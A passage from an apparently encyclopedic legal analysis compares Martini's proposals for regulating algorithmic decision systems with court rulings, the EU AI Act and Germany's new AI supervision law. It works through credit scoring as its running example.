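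| Low sensitivity: some duties, such as logging, may fall away | Class 1: constant monitoring from outside | Level 2: duties such as transparency and risk assessment |
| Considerable sensitivity: intermediate duties | Class 2: review of the system's goals | Level 3: further measures, such as prior approval |
| High sensitivity: duties such as an external audit, constant official access and reasons for decisions | Class 3: only systems whose decisions people can follow | Level 4: further measures, such as constant official oversight through a live interface |
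| No general level for bans | Class 4: no algorithmic decision systems | Level 5: complete or partial ban |

Martini accepts that the law may forbid particular uses, but his scheme has no general category for forbidden uses. Krafft and Zweig are also stricter about systems that nobody can explain, which they would exclude from class 3. Martini would require reasons even when they are technically hard to produce, and does not settle what should happen if an operator cannot provide them.

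The commission's levels resemble both proposals, and it also recommended a comply-or-explain code. This does not show that Martini persuaded the other members, because the commission's report was a collective work and the members included Klaus Müller, then head of the vzbv, which had commissioned both opinions.

### A credit score under the scheme

Suppose a credit agency confuses a woman with someone of the same name who has unpaid debts. It gives her a poor score, and a bank employee refuses her a loan. Martini would probably classify the agency's software as highly sensitive, since a bad score can also prevent someone from opening a bank account or renting a flat. The agency might seek a lower classification because it trained its model on pseudonymised records. Pseudonymisation would not have prevented the mistake, because the agency must still attach each score to a named person. Of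 the precautions Martini suggests, additional checks of the underlying data would help her most.

It is unclear whether the software would need prior approval. Martini lists credit scoring among the sectors for which legislators should consider stricter rules, which may include approval, but it is not among his main examples for approval.

Before the decision, the woman would learn that the bank was using a score and roughly how it worked. The agency would already have published its impact assessment and shown that its criteria were valid. If it used home addresses, it would have to prove that they helped predict repayment and that using them was lawful. An authority could test this through the interface by entering applicants who differed only in their address. Outsiders have struggled to run such checks. The OpenSCHUFA campaign collected credit records from volunteers to investigate Germany's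 best-known credit agency, but it got too few records, and they were too uniform.

The reasons given for the refusal would include the unpaid debts, and the woman could point out that they were not hers. If she sued for damages, she would present evidence of the confusion, and the agency would have to use its logs to show that it had acted properly. Strict liability would not normally apply, because the error did not endanger her life or health. If the agency often confused people with one another, a consumer association could take it to court.

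Krafft and Zweig also regard the potential harm from credit scoring as high. A wrong score can stop someone from building a house. If scores are generally too generous, banks may eventually stop lending, and if they are too harsh, the economy loses opportunities. However, the risk on their matrix would fall if the woman could easily get a second assessment from a human or from an agency with a different model.

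## Where courts, legislators and other scholars agreed or differed

### Whether a credit score is a decision

Article 22 GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so its reach depends on what counts as a decision. In 2017 Martini wrote that a credit score is not a decision, because it only prepares one. On his reading, the article applies only if no human decides between the calculation and the outcome. In 2019 he added that it still applies when an employee merely signs off the program's result.

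Germany also had its own rule on scoring. Under section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, companies may base a contract decision on a score only if a scientifically recognised statistical method shows that the data matter for the prediction. They may not use a score that rests on addresses alone.

Martini considered this section contrary to EU law, although he later proposed a similar test of statistical validity himself. He thought Germany lacked the power to make such a rule. The GDPR lets member states authorise automated decisions, but he did not regard a score as one. It also leaves them some room to regulate processing in the public interest, and Martini accepted that scoring matters to the credit industry and so to the whole economy. But he argued that if a general economic benefit were enough, states could justify a great deal of processing and easily undermine the GDPR. He therefore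 read this power as limited to specific public tasks.

The European Court of Justice decided the question on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. The agency told the applicant the score and roughly how scoring worked, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender does not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

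The Court rejected Martini's reading. His exception for employees who only sign off a result would have covered some of the same cases, but it would have made the bank responsible rather than the agency, which has the information. The Court's test is also easier to meet, because an employee can think about an application and still rely strongly on the score. How strongly lenders rely on scores is still disputed. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumer loans when the score is low, but SCHUFA said after the judgment that most of its customers did not treat the score as decisive on its own.

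The judgment weakened Martini's argument against section 31, because if a score can be an automated decision, Germany may be able to use the power he thought unavailable. But the Court left the Wiesbaden judges, who had serious doubts about the section, to decide whether it contained suitable safeguards and met the GDPR's general conditions for lawful processing. In February 2024 the federal government proposed a replacement that would have banned using home addresses, names and social network data in scores. The bill lapsed when the legislative term ended in early 2025.

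### What a rejected applicant may demand

In 2019 Martini found no general duty in the GDPR to explain individual decisions. Its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but he pointed out that a preamble cannot create duties by itself. He also read the passage as applying only to people who have already given the company their own view. They may then learn how it dealt with their objections. In his opinion, the right of access mainly covers the data that went into a calculation, and the right to correct wrong data does not extend to evaluations such as "emotionally stable", which nobody can check objectively.

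Martini therefore wanted legislators to create a duty to give reasons, but he rejected the more ambitious right to challenge inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that data protection law focuses on the data companies collect, although the conclusions companies draw from that data can do more harm. Their proposal covered hard-to-verify inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation. A company would have to explain why the data were relevant to the inference, why the inference was relevant to the decision, and whether its methods were reliable.

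Martini compared such inferences to opinions. German courts can forbid someone to repeat a damaging opinion, but they do not order people to retract one. He also thought an enforceable right would endanger trade secrets and restrict companies' freedom to decide. The comparison works well for a label such as "conservative" but less well for a credit score, which predicts something that either happens or does not. Still, one borrower's repayment is weak evidence of whether the score was sound. Judging the score requires data on many borrowers, which supports Martini's preference for an authority to review the whole model.

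Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice on 27 February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the right of access entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step is enough, because the customer could not understand it. Saying how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

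Martini had therefore read the right of access too narrowly. But the judgment concerns automated decisions under Article 22, so he was still right that the GDPR imposes no general duty for decisions in which a human plays a real part. On trade secrets, the Court came close to his solution of confidential inspection. A company that invokes a secret must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

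Article 86 of the AI Act goes further. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to reach a decision that significantly affects someone, even if a human makes the final choice. The person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Martini proposed a duty close to this one, but Article 86 places it on the organisation using the system, so a bank may have to explain a score it did not calculate.

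The German law implementing the Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), sets a fine of up to 50,000 euros for failing to give the explanation. The fine applies to systems used in areas such as education, employment and credit, but not to those listed under law enforcement, migration or justice. Public authorities are exempt from all fines.

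People can learn why a system rated them as it did and, if the decision was automated, contest it. But neither the judgments nor Article 86 gives them a right to reasonable inferences. On this point the law has stayed closer to Martini's position than to Wachter and Mittelstadt's.

### The AI Act and his proposals

Martini and Botta (2024), in *Nationale KI-Aufsicht*, described the AI Act as the world's first binding and democratically legitimised set of rules for the use of AI. They also noted that it closely follows product safety law. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer fall on organisations that use the system. Martini's earlier proposals concentrated on the operator, whose software affects people's rights.

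| | Martini's proposals | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Harmless software is exempt, and other typical uses have low, considerable or high sensitivity | Bans on some practices, extensive duties for high-risk systems, transparency duties for uses such as chatbots, few duties for the rest |
| Checks before use | Official approval in a few fields | Providers usually assess their own high-risk systems |
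| Logging | The duty depends on sensitivity, and operators with poor logs are at a disadvantage in court | High-risk systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months |
| Risk management | Operators of sensitive software, with a responsible expert above a certain size | Providers of high-risk systems, throughout the system's life |
| Liability | Easier proof for claimants, and strict liability for a few dangerous uses | No rules on damages |

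Martini's proposal and the EU AI Act both classify software mainly by its use and treat credit scoring as sensitive. Martini would have required an authority to confirm any lowering of a classification, whereas under the Act a provider may itself conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover profiling, so an AI system that scores individual borrowers remains high-risk.

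The Act is narrower than Martini's scheme in that it applies only to AI. His proposals would also have covered a conventional credit score based on a fixed statistical formula, and lawyers disagree about whether such a score meets the Act's definition of AI. The Act is wider in that it also regulates general-purpose models, under rules that legislators added during the negotiations. One such model can summarise a letter or assess a job applicant, so it fits poorly into a scheme that classifies typical applications.

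Martini and Botta observed that the Act creates no "KI-TÜV" to inspect every system in advance. An outside body may have to examine certain biometric systems, mainly where the provider has no common technical standards to follow. The Act's approach fits Martini's later view of prior approval, except that he still considered approval suitable for software that helps authorities award benefits. The Act requires only the provider's own assessment of such software. An authority that uses it must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and report them to the supervisory authority.

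The largest gap concerns damages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that resembled Martini's ideas. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, covers software and makes some claims easier to prove. People can claim compensation under it for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for an unfairly refused loan.

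These similarities do not show that EU legislators followed Martini, who had taken several of his ideas from existing law. In 2019 he cited the rules on algorithmic trading, which already required financial firms to label orders generated by algorithms, keep records and control their systems. The legislators could draw on the same rules and on decades of product safety law.

Some critics thought the Act too weak. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the draft relied too heavily on providers' own assessments and on private standards bodies, which would end up deciding questions about fundamental rights. The final version kept both features, so the objection still applies. Martini similarly objected to private experts making binding rules.

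In *Staatliche oder private Algorithmenregulierung?*, Spiecker gen. Döhmann justified regulation differently. Companies that use AI often gain from it while other people bear some of the harm, and outsiders cannot see how the AI produces its results. Economists regard both as forms of market failure. She also relied on the precautionary principle from technology and environmental law, which lets legislators restrict or even ban a technique before they can estimate its danger. Martini's grading requires such an estimate, so her approach is more useful for applications with no track record. Like him, she expected context to matter more than any uniform rule.

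Many companies thought the AI Act was too burdensome. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. In the government's bill in the Bundestag, the Act was still due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. Its bans had applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Under these dates, companies do not yet have to meet most of the high-risk duties in the table. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it will probably have little effect before then.

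### Who supervises AI in Germany

Martini changed his mind about how algorithms should be supervised. In 2019 he described the existing system as a patchwork of competition, financial, media, data protection and anti-discrimination bodies. He saw the appeal of a single authority for algorithms, which could build technical knowledge quickly, but he doubted that it could master so many areas of law. Germany's constitution also leaves enforcement of most federal laws to the states, and EU law protects the role of the data protection authorities. He therefore proposed a federal support unit, similar to the institute that sets Germany's measurement standards. It would develop test methods and lend specialist teams to the existing authorities, which would continue to make the decisions.

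Five years later, Martini and Botta recommended concentrating supervision in one federal authority as far as possible. The AI Act probably explains much of the change. It required each member state to name at least one authority to monitor the AI market, and Germany could assign this new task without taking existing powers away from the data protection authorities. Martini and Botta also argued that divided enforcement makes conflicting interpretations likely, since up to 80 German authorities monitor product safety and 18 enforce data protection law. They preferred an existing authority because a new one would spend its crucial first years organising itself and competing for scarce staff.

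They compared four candidates for AI supervisor and ruled out the Federal Cartel Office and the Federal Office for Information Security as not independent enough, because ministries supervise both. They concluded from the Court of Justice's case law that no ministry may instruct an AI supervisor or even review whether its decisions are lawful.

The federal data protection commissioner is independent, but state commissioners supervise most private companies, so putting the federal commissioner in charge of AI would still leave responsibility for AI and data protection divided. The Act also expects supervisors to promote innovation, which might conflict with the commissioner's role in protecting personal data. Martini and Botta therefore favoured the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, energy and other networks, provided that the government treated AI supervision mainly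 as economic regulation and made the agency more independent.

Martini and Botta thought the federal government could supervise state and municipal authorities that use AI only under a treaty with the states or after a constitutional amendment, because the constitution generally forbids mixing federal and state administration. Without either, the states would have to supervise their own authorities. David Roth-Isigkeit, a law professor at Speyer, took a stricter view, according to heise online's *AI regulation*. He thought Germany could not combine a central authority with state authorities for particular sectors at all.

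Germany was supposed to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. The current government presented its first proposal only that September, according to IEP (2026), a Berlin institute for European policy. Pappelbaum (2026) reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that the Bundesrat approved the law in July 2026, after an attempt to send it to the mediation committee failed.

The law, as printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes the Federal Network Agency responsible unless it names another body. Financial supervisors oversee AI in banking and insurance, and product safety authorities remain responsible for the products they already monitor. The states supervise their own public bodies and media companies' use of AI in journalism and advertising. The Weizenbaum-Institut, which studies digital society, noted that the ministry had passed over the federal data protection commissioner partly because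 data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation. Martini and Botta had also listed this inexperience as a weakness.

The law also provides for a competence centre at the Federal Network Agency, much like the support unit Martini proposed in 2019, which helps other authorities with complex decisions when they ask. Authorities may inspect systems remotely through programming interfaces and bring in private helpers for technical work, as he had also proposed.

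The law guarantees complete independence to the agency's three-member chamber, which supervises sensitive uses of AI in areas such as law enforcement, migration and justice. But if the agency suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it can act. If they do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case, even though the tax authority is part of the ministry's own administration. The ministry's role is hard to reconcile with the independence Martini and Botta thought EU law required.

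In a statement to the Bundestag before the law passed, Botta (2026) welcomed the agency's leading role but said the bill still had defects under EU law and important gaps. Fetic (2026) warned that the many authorities involved must not interpret the Act differently, especially in sensitive fields that now fell mainly to the states. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which reviews the cost of federal legislation, put the yearly administrative cost at about 15.9 million euros for the federation and 33.1 million for the states. Supervision is therefore less centralised than the agency's leading role suggests.

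A single refused loan can still involve three authorities. The financial regulator BaFin would normally oversee the bank's AI system, and the Federal Network Agency would generally oversee the credit agency's. A state data protection authority would apply the GDPR to the score. But the applicant can send any complaint under the AI Act to the Federal Network Agency, which must forward it to the right authority.
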